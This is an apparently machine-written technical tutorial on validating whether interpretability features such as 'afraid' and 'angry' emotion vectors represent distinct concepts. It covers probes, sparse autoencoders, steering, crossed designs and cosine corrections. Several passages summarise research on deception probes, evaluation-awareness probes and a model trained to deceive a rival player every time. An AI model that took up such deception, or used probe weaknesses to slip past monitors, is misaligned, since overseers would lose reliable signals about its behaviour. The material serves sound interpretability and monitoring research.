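# Testing whether interpretability features stand for distinct concepts

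## What it means for two features to stand for distinct concepts

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between input and output. In language models, they often look for a *feature*, which is a direction or unit in the network's internal activity that they claim stands for a concept, such as fear, anger, flattery or refusal. They name the feature after the concept and treat a high value as a sign of that concept. The name is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. Two features with different names may capture two concepts, but they may also capture the same concept, capture a mixture of concepts, or reflect something else in the examples used to find them.

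Two vectors from one model can have different labels, such as "afraid" and "angry", without standing for distinct concepts. The "afraid" vector might score high on a message about a break-in and the "angry" vector on a message about a colleague who steals credit, yet both could be picking up one general signal for "bad situation". Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built both vectors, along with 169 others, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The largest axis of variation among the 171 vectors ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, with fear and anger on the same side. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) replicated this link to valence, the pleasantness of an emotion, in two open-weight models, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.76. A general good-or-bad signal is therefore a serious rival explanation in more than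 one model.

### Activations, directions and three kinds of feature

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The numbers the model computes as it runs are its activations. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, each token position has a vector called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. We write $h$ for the residual stream at one position after one layer.

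A list of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The dot product $h \cdot v$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then sum) scores how far $h$ points along the direction $v$. Most work on features assumes that concepts correspond to such directions. Researchers get these directions in three common ways.

A *difference-in-means vector* needs two sets of texts, $D^+$ with the concept and $D^-$ without it. The researcher runs the model on both, averages the activations within each set and subtracts:

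$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for text $x$, usually averaged over its tokens. The choice of $D^-$ matters as much as the choice of $D^+$. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, and they define a direction by the pair rather than by a single concept. On this view, "angry" against "calm" is a different feature from "angry" against all other emotions.

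A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from activations $h$. It is most often a logistic regression, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for texts with the concept and low for the rest. The trained $w$ then serves as the feature's direction. Anything in the activations that helps separate the two labels can affect $w$, even if the researcher didn't intend it to.

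A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is trained without labels. It turns the activation $h$ into a longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, then reconstructs $h$ as $\hat h = b + Dz$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few nonzero entries. Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*, and the matching column of $D$ is its direction. Researchers name the latents after training, for instance by reading the texts that activate them, and may find one concept spread over several latents.

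*Steering* adds a feature's direction to the activations, or raises its value, while the model runs, with $\alpha$ setting the strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

*Ablation* removes a feature from the activations, or fixes it at a neutral value $c$, while the model runs:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v - c)\,\hat v$$

In this formula, $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, and $c = 0$ removes the feature. For a latent, the researcher changes one entry of $z$ to get $z'$ and adds only the decoded difference, $D(z' - z)$, to $h$. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, explains that replacing $h$ with $\hat h$ would also discard whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the measured effect would reflect both the edit and that loss.

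### How a claim of distinctness can fail

Two features most clearly fail to be distinct when they are *redundant*, meaning that they represent the same concept and can replace each other. For example, features labeled "afraid" and "angry" are redundant if both respond to bad situations in general and neither distinguishes between kinds of bad situations.

A *conflated feature* mixes two or more concepts, and accuracy alone cannot detect it. Klein (2026) gives a proof in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that carries over to emotions. Let $T$ be 1 if a text expresses fear and 0 if not, let $N$ be the same for anger, and compare the scores $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + 0.5N$. Under $s_2$, fearful texts get 1 or 1.5 and all others get 0 or 0.5. Both scores therefore rank every fearful text above every other text and have an AUC of 1. (AUC is the chance that a random text with the concept outscores a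 random text without it; guessing gives 0.5.) But adding anger to a text raises $s_2$ even if the fear stays the same.

The problem also occurs in trained probes. Klein fitted many linear readouts for a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service, using training data in which opinions of the service and food agreed 90% of the time. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, several readouts were statistically tied with the most accurate one. When only the opinion of the food changed, the "service" scores of these tied readouts moved by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service.

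Two vectors can also have a *shared component* and each have a distinct part. For example, the vector for "afraid" might be $s + f$ and the vector for "angry" $s + a$, where $s$ is the part that represents a bad situation. If the three parts are at right angles, with $s$ of length 2 and $f$ and $a$ of length 1, the cosine between the two vectors is $4/5 = 0.8$. (The cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.) A researcher who looks only at the cosine may call the vectors redundant and miss $f$ and $a$. Testing only how well each vector works has a different problem, because the researcher may miss that steering with either one mostly pushes along $s$.

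Subtracting the common part is the obvious remedy, but the result depends on what one subtracts. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for pain from 25 models and report cosines with fear of only 0.12 and 0.09 in their two sets of sentences. They built each pain vector by subtracting the mean of control sentences, which included the fearful ones. As they say, this pushes the pain vectors away from fear by construction, and pain does share a substantial component with fear and negative emotion. The low cosines therefore describe what was left after the subtraction and are not evidence that there was little overlap before it.

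A *confound of the data* is harder to see from inside an experiment. Stories about anger may contain more dialogue and slammed doors, and stories about fear more darkness and footsteps, so a vector can separate the two sets on vocabulary alone. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how well vocabulary identifies emotions, using stories about twelve emotions written under instructions never to name the emotion. The stories came from a replication because the originals are not public. He replaced the language model's activations with static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Averaged over a story, these embeddings picked out the right emotion with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Leaving the word "angry" out of the stories is therefore weak protection against a lexical confound. The result does not show that a model relies only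 on word associations, and Barenholtz acknowledges that language models outperform static vectors on several tests.

Finally, the model may encode a distinction that it does not use. Its activations may separate fear from anger while its output depends only on how bad the situation is. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example with a single feature, a direction meant to predict when a model capitulates. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the direction predicted the label well above chance, with a score of 0.632, but ablating it did not change the model's behaviour. Another model's direction scored 0.778, and ablating it cut the rate of flips by 4.8 percentage points. The null result in Qwen could also have arisen because such a weakly predictive direction is a poor estimate of one that the model does use, so ablating it removes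 too little to matter.

### Constructs, convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of personality and ability, and their vocabulary also applies to features. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a *construct* as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". For a feature, the construct is the concept being measured, such as fear. The "afraid" vector, a probe's output and a human rating of the text are measurements of that construct, not the construct itself.

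Their example is a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using X only to predict sweating needs no further justification. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more over a failed exam. A correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale supports the anxiety claim. It is fairly safe to reject the ambition explanation because X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, and a measure of ambition should have some.

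Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure with two requirements. *Convergent validity* is agreement between different measurements of the same construct. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that measurements of different constructs do not measure the same thing, so a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of other constructs. Their classic example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, recognition of mental states) correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated with the corresponding part of a general test of mental alertness at 0.31 to 0.48. The parts had at least as much in common with the general test as with each other, so the data gave no evidence of a separate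 social intelligence.

Campbell and Fiske also point out that a score always reflects the method as well as the trait. For a feature, the method includes the texts, the layer and the way of extracting the direction. Two vectors from one set of stories may resemble each other because the same model wrote all the stories. The researcher therefore needs at least two concepts and two methods. Let $F_1$ and $A_1$ be fear and anger scores from vectors made with stories, and $F_2$ and $A_2$ the scores from probes trained on dialogues, all computed on the same new texts. With $r$ for correlation, distinct concepts should give

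$$r(F_1, F_2) > r(F_1, A_2) \quad\text{and}\quad r(F_1, F_2) > r(F_1, A_1)$$

and likewise with fear and anger exchanged. The left-hand condition looks almost too weak to state, but Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed it. The right-hand one is harder to meet, because $F_1$ and $A_1$ share a method and $F_1$ and $F_2$ do not.

Two features can stand for distinct concepts and still correlate. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, and they often occur in the same scenes, so good measurements of them should correlate, but less than two measurements of fear do. A correlation near zero would be a reason to check whether someone had subtracted what the two measurements have in common.

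Agreement between nearly identical methods also doesn't count as convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske call it reliability. When Scherbakov and colleagues split their 1,000 stories per side into halves and made a vector from each, the two vectors had a cosine of 0.994 or more. This shows that the method is repeatable, but not what it captures. A method still has to be repeatable before its vectors can be used to tell concepts apart. With only eight stories per side, two vectors for the same concept had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, so a cosine of 0.4 between "afraid" and "angry" at that sample size would not be evidence that the concepts differ.

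### Three claims of rising strength

"These two features stand for distinct concepts" can mean that the concepts can be told apart in the activations, that each can be changed without changing the other, or that the model uses them separately. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same distinctions for a single feature, which may predict sentiment, help to steer it, or mediate the model's decision about it. The first claim needs to be tested by comparing the features, the second by steering, and the third by ablation and behavioural tests.

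The concepts can be *told apart* if the "afraid" score follows fear when anger stays fixed, and the "angry" score follows anger when fear stays fixed. That is enough for a monitor that has to flag angry messages but not frightened ones. Data that vary the two concepts independently can rule out redundancy and expose conflation, and further controls can deal with confounds. These tests don't show how the model uses the difference, if at all.

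Whether each can be *changed without the other* depends on what happens under intervention. If a researcher steers or ablates "afraid", the resulting change in anger is a *cross-effect*. A feature's *selectivity* is the size of its effect on its own concept relative to its cross-effects. Reducing a model's anger without also reducing its caution requires selective features, and good separation in the activations does not guarantee selectivity. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and topic they controlled. By correlational measures, most SAE latents were sensitive to only one of these concepts. Steering the best latent for one concept nevertheless shifted several others. For every type of SAE they tabulated, a feature's effect on its own concept was on average smaller than the sum of its cross-effects, though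 no single cross-effect need be larger than the intended effect. Citing earlier work by Arad and colleagues, they suggest this may be because the latents that detect a concept in the input hardly overlap with those that control it in the output.

The claim that the model *uses the concepts separately* is about its ordinary runs, when nobody is editing its activations, so successful steering cannot establish it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, in which the edited direction combined two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second, which changed the model's answer by a route the model had not been using. Ablation is a more direct test because it removes something that was already there. Its most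 informative result is a double dissociation, where removing the fear feature impairs only the task that needs fear, and removing the anger feature impairs only the task that needs anger. But if the model has a second pathway for the same information, removing a feature that it does use may change nothing.

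## Stating the rival explanations and building the test data

Suppose a researcher steers a model with its "afraid" vector, and its text becomes both more fearful and angrier. This result fits the explanation that "afraid" and "angry" are a single feature for bad situations, but it also fits the explanation that they are two features with a common part. The result only helps if the researcher wrote down in advance what each explanation predicts and where the predictions differ. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) did something similar for deception, testing whether models encode it as a single direction, a subspace of several dimensions, a cone of directions, or a proxy for the entropy of the computation.

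For fear and anger, the main rivals predict the following. The predictions for the "angry" vector are the same with the roles exchanged.

| Explanation | Steering with "afraid" | Ablating "afraid" |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | Fear and anger both rise, in the same proportion as when steering with "angry" | Tasks that need fear and tasks that need anger both suffer, as they do when ablating "angry" |
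| Shared component plus specific parts | Both rise, but fear rises more; without the shared part, only fear rises | Both kinds of task suffer, fear tasks more |
| Two separate features | Fear rises and anger stays the same | Only fear tasks suffer |
| Surface confound | The surface trait increases (more darkness and footsteps), and fear rises only if the trait brings it along | Fear tasks suffer only on texts with the trait |

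Anger would rise along with fear whether the two share a single feature or only a component, so the useful test is to remove the common part. In the earlier example, the vectors are $s + f$ and $s + a$, where $s$, $f$ and $a$ are at right angles, $s$ has length 2, and $f$ and $a$ have length 1. If fear and anger in the output grow with the dot products of the activation with these two vectors, adding $s + f$ raises fear by 5 units and anger by 4, a cross-effect of 0.8 relative to the effect on fear. Adding $f$ alone raises fear by 1 and anger by 0. If there were only one shared feature, removing $s$ would leave nothing that affects fear.

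The surface explanation predicts nothing until the surface trait is specified. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a study of emotion in language models, uses topic as the trait. If a model encodes topic rather than emotion, stories about grief over a bereavement should cluster with bereavement stories that express other emotions, not with stories about grief over a career.

### Crossing the two concepts

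Testing these predictions requires a *crossed design*, with stories of four kinds: fear and anger, fear only, anger only, and neither. If fear and anger always occur together in the stories, their labels are identical, and a method that uses only the texts and labels must return the same vector for both.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a simple game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In ally conversations, the true bit is always the required answer, so a "truth" probe trained on them is equally a "required answer" probe. In rival conversations, the two are opposites. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it deceived the rival every time. The probe trained on ally conversations then had an AUC of 0.006 on rival ones, meaning it ranked almost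 every pair of cases the wrong way round. One could easily mistake this result for evidence that the model hides the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

The true bit was therefore still readable. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, since the second probe also had about twice as many training examples. And because the model always gave the required answer, the comparison can't show whether the first probe tracked the rule of the game or the model's upcoming reply.

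### How unequal cells mix the vectors

Real data are rarely this extreme, but partial overlap causes the same problem to a smaller degree. Suppose fear adds a vector $f$ to the activations and anger adds a vector $a$, with $f$ and $a$ at right angles and equally long, so that the two concepts are perfectly distinct. The table shows the difference-in-means vectors from three sets of 400 stories.

| Both | Fear only | Anger only | Neither | "Afraid" vector | "Angry" vector | Cosine |
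|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | $f$ | $a$ | 0 |
| 160 | 40 | 40 | 160 | $f + 0.6a$ | $a + 0.6f$ | 0.88 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | $f + a$ | $f + a$ | 1 |

In the middle row, 160 of the 200 fearful stories also contain anger (80%), but only 40 of the 200 stories without fear do (20%). Subtracting the means leaves $0.8a - 0.2a = 0.6a$ in the "afraid" vector. In general,

$$v_{\text{afraid}} = f + \big[P(\text{anger} \mid \text{fear}) - P(\text{anger} \mid \text{no fear})\big]\,a$$

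Two unrelated concepts have a cosine of 0.88 purely because of which stories the researcher collected. Using equal numbers of stories with and without fear doesn't prevent this, since all three sets have 200 of each.

If every cell has at least some stories, the researcher can correct for the imbalance by taking the difference within each level of anger and then averaging. With $m_{11}$ for the mean activation of stories with both emotions, $m_{10}$ for fear only, $m_{01}$ for anger only and $m_{00}$ for neither,

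$$v_{\text{afraid}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_{11} - m_{01}) + (m_{10} - m_{00})\big]$$

This weighting makes the estimate noisier, because the cells with 40 stories now count as much as those with 160. If all stories are equally noisy, the variance is 56% higher than it would be with 100 stories per cell. Weighting also can't correct for a cell that has no stories.

The two differences in this formula are also worth comparing with each other, because fear may look different in the activations when anger is present. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found such a case with truth and negation. A direction trained only on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", separated true from false ones but failed on negated statements. They modelled the activation for a statement as

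$$\hat h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative and $-1$ for negated. If $p$ is always $+1$, the data only reveal the sum $t_G + t_P$. With both kinds of statement, a least-squares fit can separate the two. On topics left out of the fit, $t_G$ ranked true above false in both kinds of statement with AUCs near 1. For $t_P$ the AUC was near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones. A "truth" vector from affirmative statements alone is thus a mixture, and nothing in those statements could have revealed it.

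### Matching the texts

Crossing controls only for the concepts that the researcher crosses. Researchers usually control for anything else that might differ between the cells by making the texts as similar as possible. In a *minimal pair*, two texts differ only in the concept. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style, length and topic, where one prompt suggests a test and the other ordinary use. In one of their checks, Sofroniew and colleagues went further and changed only a number, the dose of a painkiller that the user reports having taken.

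*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) contains 192 such pairs for emotion. In one version of a scene, a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the other, he finds that the fund has grown by four percent. Pairs like this take a lot of work to write, and they don't control for whether something bad has happened, so a general "bad situation" feature separates the two versions as well as an anger feature does. To compare fear with anger, the researcher needs a pair in which the same scene turns frightening in one version and infuriating in the other.

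Keeman's stories also never name the emotion or use a close synonym. This rules out the explanation that a feature responds only to a word such as "furious", but other vocabulary still differs. Scoring the stories with a standard list of positive and negative words could separate the emotional ones from their twins, because the emotional ones more often contain words such as "death" and "wrong". A neural emotion classifier picked the intended emotion for only 5.2% of these stories, against 82.5% for stories with emotion words. The classifier may have relied on keywords, or many of the stories may not clearly express one emotion. Ratings from human readers could settle this, and a researcher should collect them before using the stories to tell fear from anger.

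Balancing topics means writing about every emotion on the same list of topics, so that the topics cancel when one subtracts the means. Keeman chose six areas of life that can each give rise to all eight emotions. Financial betrayal, for example, can bring rage at the thief or terror about a child's future. The emotional texts could still stand out as more vivid, so the set includes 48 detailed descriptions without any human stakes, such as a lathe machining brass. With balanced topics, some combinations of topic and emotion are strained, and the writer may fall back on stock scenes for them. Paraphrasing each story several times is an easy way to vary the wording, but paraphrases of one story are not independent, so they all have to go on the same side of the split between training and test data.

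### Holding out templates

Texts that share a template can also share a bias, and adding more of them doesn't remove it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to tell a model that it is being tested and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then put identical tasks inside all 36 combinations. Two directions made from the same combination with different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for two directions from different combinations. A researcher who used only one template would have found an almost perfectly repeatable "evaluation" direction that mostly reflected the wording.

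More tasks would not have helped. Noël estimated how reliably the score could rank four models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability would be 0.021 with one template and unlimited tasks, and 0.541 with unlimited templates. The exact values depend on how different the 36 combinations are, which Noël chose. Similarly, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance to the choice of prompt.

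The researcher should therefore make the vectors with some templates and test them on others, without refitting. In Jayabahu's tests of 14 versions of a system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, probes refitted to each version had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. A researcher who saw only the refitted probes' scores could have concluded that the prompt changed how the model represents truth, when much of the change was in the probes. Holding out templates leaves less data for making the vectors, and the test covers only templates that someone thought to write. If a model writes the stories, its writing habits act as a template too, so *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* made its emotion vectors from two collections of stories, each written by a different model.

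A last option is to clean the vector after making it. Sofroniew and colleagues ran their model on emotionally neutral text, found the directions along which the activations varied most, and kept enough of them to explain half of the variance. They then removed these directions from each emotion vector:

$$v' = v - UU^{\top}v$$

where the columns of $U$ are the neutral directions, at right angles and of length 1. This reduced token-to-token fluctuations, and their main findings also held without it. It can't remove a confound that hardly varies in neutral text, such as slammed doors in angry stories. Like the subtraction in *The Pain Axis*, it may also remove part of what two concepts share, so a researcher who uses it should report the cosine before and after.

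### The knowledge probes that found something else

The best-known failure of this kind began with an attempt to do without labels. Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), wanted to read off what a model knows even where humans don't know the answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question and makes two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". It then trains a probe $p$ to make the following loss small, summed over all questions:

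$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. The idea was that knowledge has this structure and few other features do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the structure is not specific to knowledge. A probe could instead track any property $h$ of the question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If the probe outputs $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$, both terms are exactly zero, so no probe can do better. They separately tested whether training would find such a probe, using film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

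The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes told banana from shed perfectly. Two simpler unsupervised methods also detected which word had been added. The researchers then replaced the word with the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, the prompt only showed that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while the other methods mostly stayed accurate.

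A probe trained with labels did well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answer. The unsupervised methods had found whatever was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues also question their own result, noting that the "Alice" probe may not represent her opinion and could instead be detecting whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the text.

The random word matters even though it is the same in both texts of a pair and should cancel. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that this is because the model also represents the combination of the word and the answer, which differs within a pair. They grouped the pairs by their average activation, which reflects the random word but not the answer, and standardised each group separately. With Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS on the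 random-word task from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels. They note that the method doesn't help distinguish what the model knows from what a character in the text believes.

The problem was still open in 2026. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods that use either no labels or labels only from easier tasks, and found none of them reliable. On maths problems, adding a note that a character agrees with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation mostly lowered it by less than 5. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method followed the speaker's political leaning instead.

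Labels on the target task are not enough either if they correlate with something else. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with everyday requests, and only the benchmark questions have a rigid format. Devbunova rewrote everyday requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and a probe trained in the usual way on Llama-3.1-8B classified 94.5% of them as tests. It detected none of the test items in conversational form. Training on all four combinations of purpose and format lowered the false alarm rate to 7.2%, and the probe then detected every conversational test item.

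The evidence for that repair is less conclusive than the evidence for the failure. The conversational test items all came from one dialogue dataset, and the probe was trained on part of that dataset before being tested on the rest, so it may have learned to recognise the source. Some of the rewritten requests also contained an answer that the rewriting model had filled in. With these included, the false alarm rate was only 55% to 70%. It rose when they were cleaned up, because the filled-in answers had been hiding part of the confound.

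### Fixing the smallest cross-effect that counts

Even with good data, a measured cross-effect will almost never be exactly zero, so the researcher has to decide before the experiment how large an effect would count against distinctness. Otherwise, any effect could be dismissed as small.

This requires a common scale. On the anger scale, 0 is the average anger rating of stories with neither emotion, and 1 is the average for stories with anger only. The fear scale is defined the same way, with fear-only stories at 1. The researcher uses separate pilot prompts to find the steering strength that raises fear by 1. The cross-effect is the change in anger at that strength. Readers may find frightening text slightly angry even when its author intended no anger, so the cross-effect should be compared with the anger rating of the fear-only stories, not with 0.

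Suppose the researcher sets the limit at 0.2 above that baseline. In the example with $s + f$ and $s + a$, the cross-effect relative to the main effect is $|s|^2 / (|s|^2 + |f|^2)$, which equals 0.2 when $s$ is half as long as $f$. Two features can therefore share a part up to half the length of $f$ and stay within the limit. A researcher who wants to reduce a model's anger without changing its caution may find this too loose and choose 0.1.

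The conclusion then depends on the 90% confidence interval for the excess over the baseline. If the whole interval lies between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, the features pass. If it lies wholly outside that range, the result counts against distinctness, and if it crosses a limit, the experiment hasn't decided the matter. For a limit $\delta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of the change in anger from prompt to prompt, treating the baseline as known, an 80% chance of passing when the true excess is zero takes roughly

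$$n = 8.6\,(\sigma/\delta)^2$$

independent prompts. With $\sigma = 0.5$ that is about 54 prompts for a limit of 0.2 and 215 for a limit of 0.1. Prompts from one template are not independent, so the real number is higher. Keeman ran into this problem with an earlier set of 96 stories, which had an 80% chance of detecting differences in cosine only if they were at least 0.009. The observed differences were between 0.001 and 0.005. The new set has twice as many emotional stories but also twice as many topic areas, so each combination of emotion and topic area still has only four.

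## Comparing features without intervening

After balancing the stories and holding out some templates, the researcher can compare the "afraid" and "angry" features without changing anything in the model. These comparisons test the weakest of the three claims, that the activations distinguish fear from anger. They take little compute, but several can give wrong results for reasons unrelated to the model.

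### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The usual first step is to compute the cosine between the two feature vectors, $u \cdot v / (|u|\,|v|)$. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. If $u$ points along the first axis and $v$ is a random vector of length 1, the cosine is the first entry of $v$. The squares of the $d$ entries of $v$ sum to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the cosine's typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is 0.016 for $d = 4{,}096$, a common width for a model with 8 billion parameters. A cosine of 0.2 is about 13 times that, too large to be chance.

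That baseline treats all directions as equally likely. Activations usually vary far more along a few directions than along the rest, and so do vectors made from them. For random vectors with covariance $\Sigma$, the effective number of dimensions is roughly $d_{\text{eff}} = (\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2 / \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If $d_{\text{eff}}$ is only 25, the chance level is 0.2. For a safer baseline, one can shuffle the fear and anger labels separately, recompute both vectors and record their cosine, repeating this several hundred times.

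A shared part can explain a cosine well above chance. If $s$ has length 3 and $f$ and $a$ have length 4 in the earlier vectors $s + f$ and $s + a$, the cosine is $9/25 = 0.36$, and without $s$ it is 0. To remove $s$, the researcher has to estimate it from other material, such as the difference between sad or disgusted stories and happy or calm ones. Subtracting the average of the two vectors instead would leave $(f - a)/2$ and $(a - f)/2$, which point in exactly opposite directions whatever $f$ and $a$ are.

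### Correcting for noise

A vector made from a finite set of stories is the true difference plus sampling noise. Noise from separate samples is nearly at right angles to everything else, so it makes the vectors longer and adds almost nothing to their dot product. This lowers their cosine similarity, so two estimates of one concept can look like estimates of two different concepts.

The researcher can measure this by splitting the stories for each concept into halves, making a vector from each half and taking the cosine between them. If $c$ is the observed cosine between "afraid" and "angry", and $r_F$ and $r_A$ are the split-half cosines, then the corrected value is

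$$\cos(v_F, v_A) \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{r_F\, r_A}}$$

With $c = 0.6$ and both split-half cosines at 0.7, this gives a corrected cosine of 0.86. The calculation is right only if $c$ also comes from half-size samples. If $c$ comes from all the stories, the halves overstate the noise, and the researcher should first replace each $r$ by $2r/(1+r)$. Here that raises $r$ to 0.82 and lowers the corrected cosine to 0.73. A corrected value above 1 suggests that the split-half cosines are too uncertain to use.

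The correction can reverse a conclusion. Scherbakov and colleagues made their vectors from eight stories per side. With vectors that noisy, an observed cosine of 0.4 between two concepts would correct to about 0.93, which would make them nearly redundant.

How many stories are enough depends on how far apart the two sets lie relative to their spread. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio,

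$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{|v|^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^+ + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^-}$$

where $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariances of the activations with and without the concept. In synthetic data, where they knew the true direction, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched it. The algebra points the same way. If $v$ is the true difference, two independent vectors from $n$ stories per side have an expected cosine of about $n\,\mathrm{SNR}/(1 + n\,\mathrm{SNR})$. An SNR of 0.05 gives 0.67 with 40 stories per side and 0.9 with 180.

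None of this removes a bias that both halves share, such as the template wording that dominated Noël's directions.

### What subtraction does to the cosine

Researchers with several concepts often make each vector by subtracting the mean over all of them, $v_i = m_i - \bar m$, where $m_i$ is the mean activation for concept $i$. This forces the cosines down whatever the model represents, as a short derivation shows. The $k$ vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

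$$0 = \Big|\sum_i v_i\Big|^2 = \sum_i |v_i|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \cdot v_j$$

If all the vectors have length $L$ and $\bar c$ is the average cosine between different ones, the right-hand side is $kL^2 + k(k-1)L^2\,\bar c$, and therefore

$$\bar c = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

For the 171 emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues studied, the average cosine would be $-0.006$, which is negligible. For three concepts it would be $-0.5$. For two it is exactly $-1$, even without equal lengths, because $v_1 = -v_2$. Subtracting the mean of fear and anger from each, for example, always makes them exact opposites. The value $-1/(k-1)$ is also the lowest that $k$ vectors with equal pairwise cosines can reach. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) note the same minimum for equal correlations, about $-0.11$ with ten variables.

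Subtracting the mean of one set of neutral stories from both concept means has the opposite effect. Suppose the three means contain only noise, $e_F$, $e_A$ and $e_0$, equally long and at right angles. The vectors $e_F - e_0$ and $e_A - e_0$ have a dot product of $|e_0|^2$ and squared lengths of $2|e_0|^2$, so their cosine is 0.5 even though they contain no signal. Using different neutral stories for each concept removes this shared noise. The split-half vectors need separate neutral stories too, or their cosine will be too high for the same reason.

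### Testing a probe on the other concept

*Cross-classification* trains a probe on one concept and tests it on another. The researcher trains the "afraid" probe on stories with and without fear, then measures how well it separates anger-only stories from stories with neither emotion. A score near chance (an AUC of 0.5) means the probe doesn't respond to anger. Mueller and colleagues ran this check with their controlled sentences, and each probe did well on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. Probes for fear and anger are less likely to score at chance on each other's emotion.

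The example with $s$ of length 3 shows what to expect. Suppose fear adds $s + f$ to the activations, anger adds $s + a$, and there is random variation with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction. The AUCs then depend on the direction used for scoring:

| Direction | Fear only against neither | Anger only against neither | Fear only against anger only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s + f$ | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
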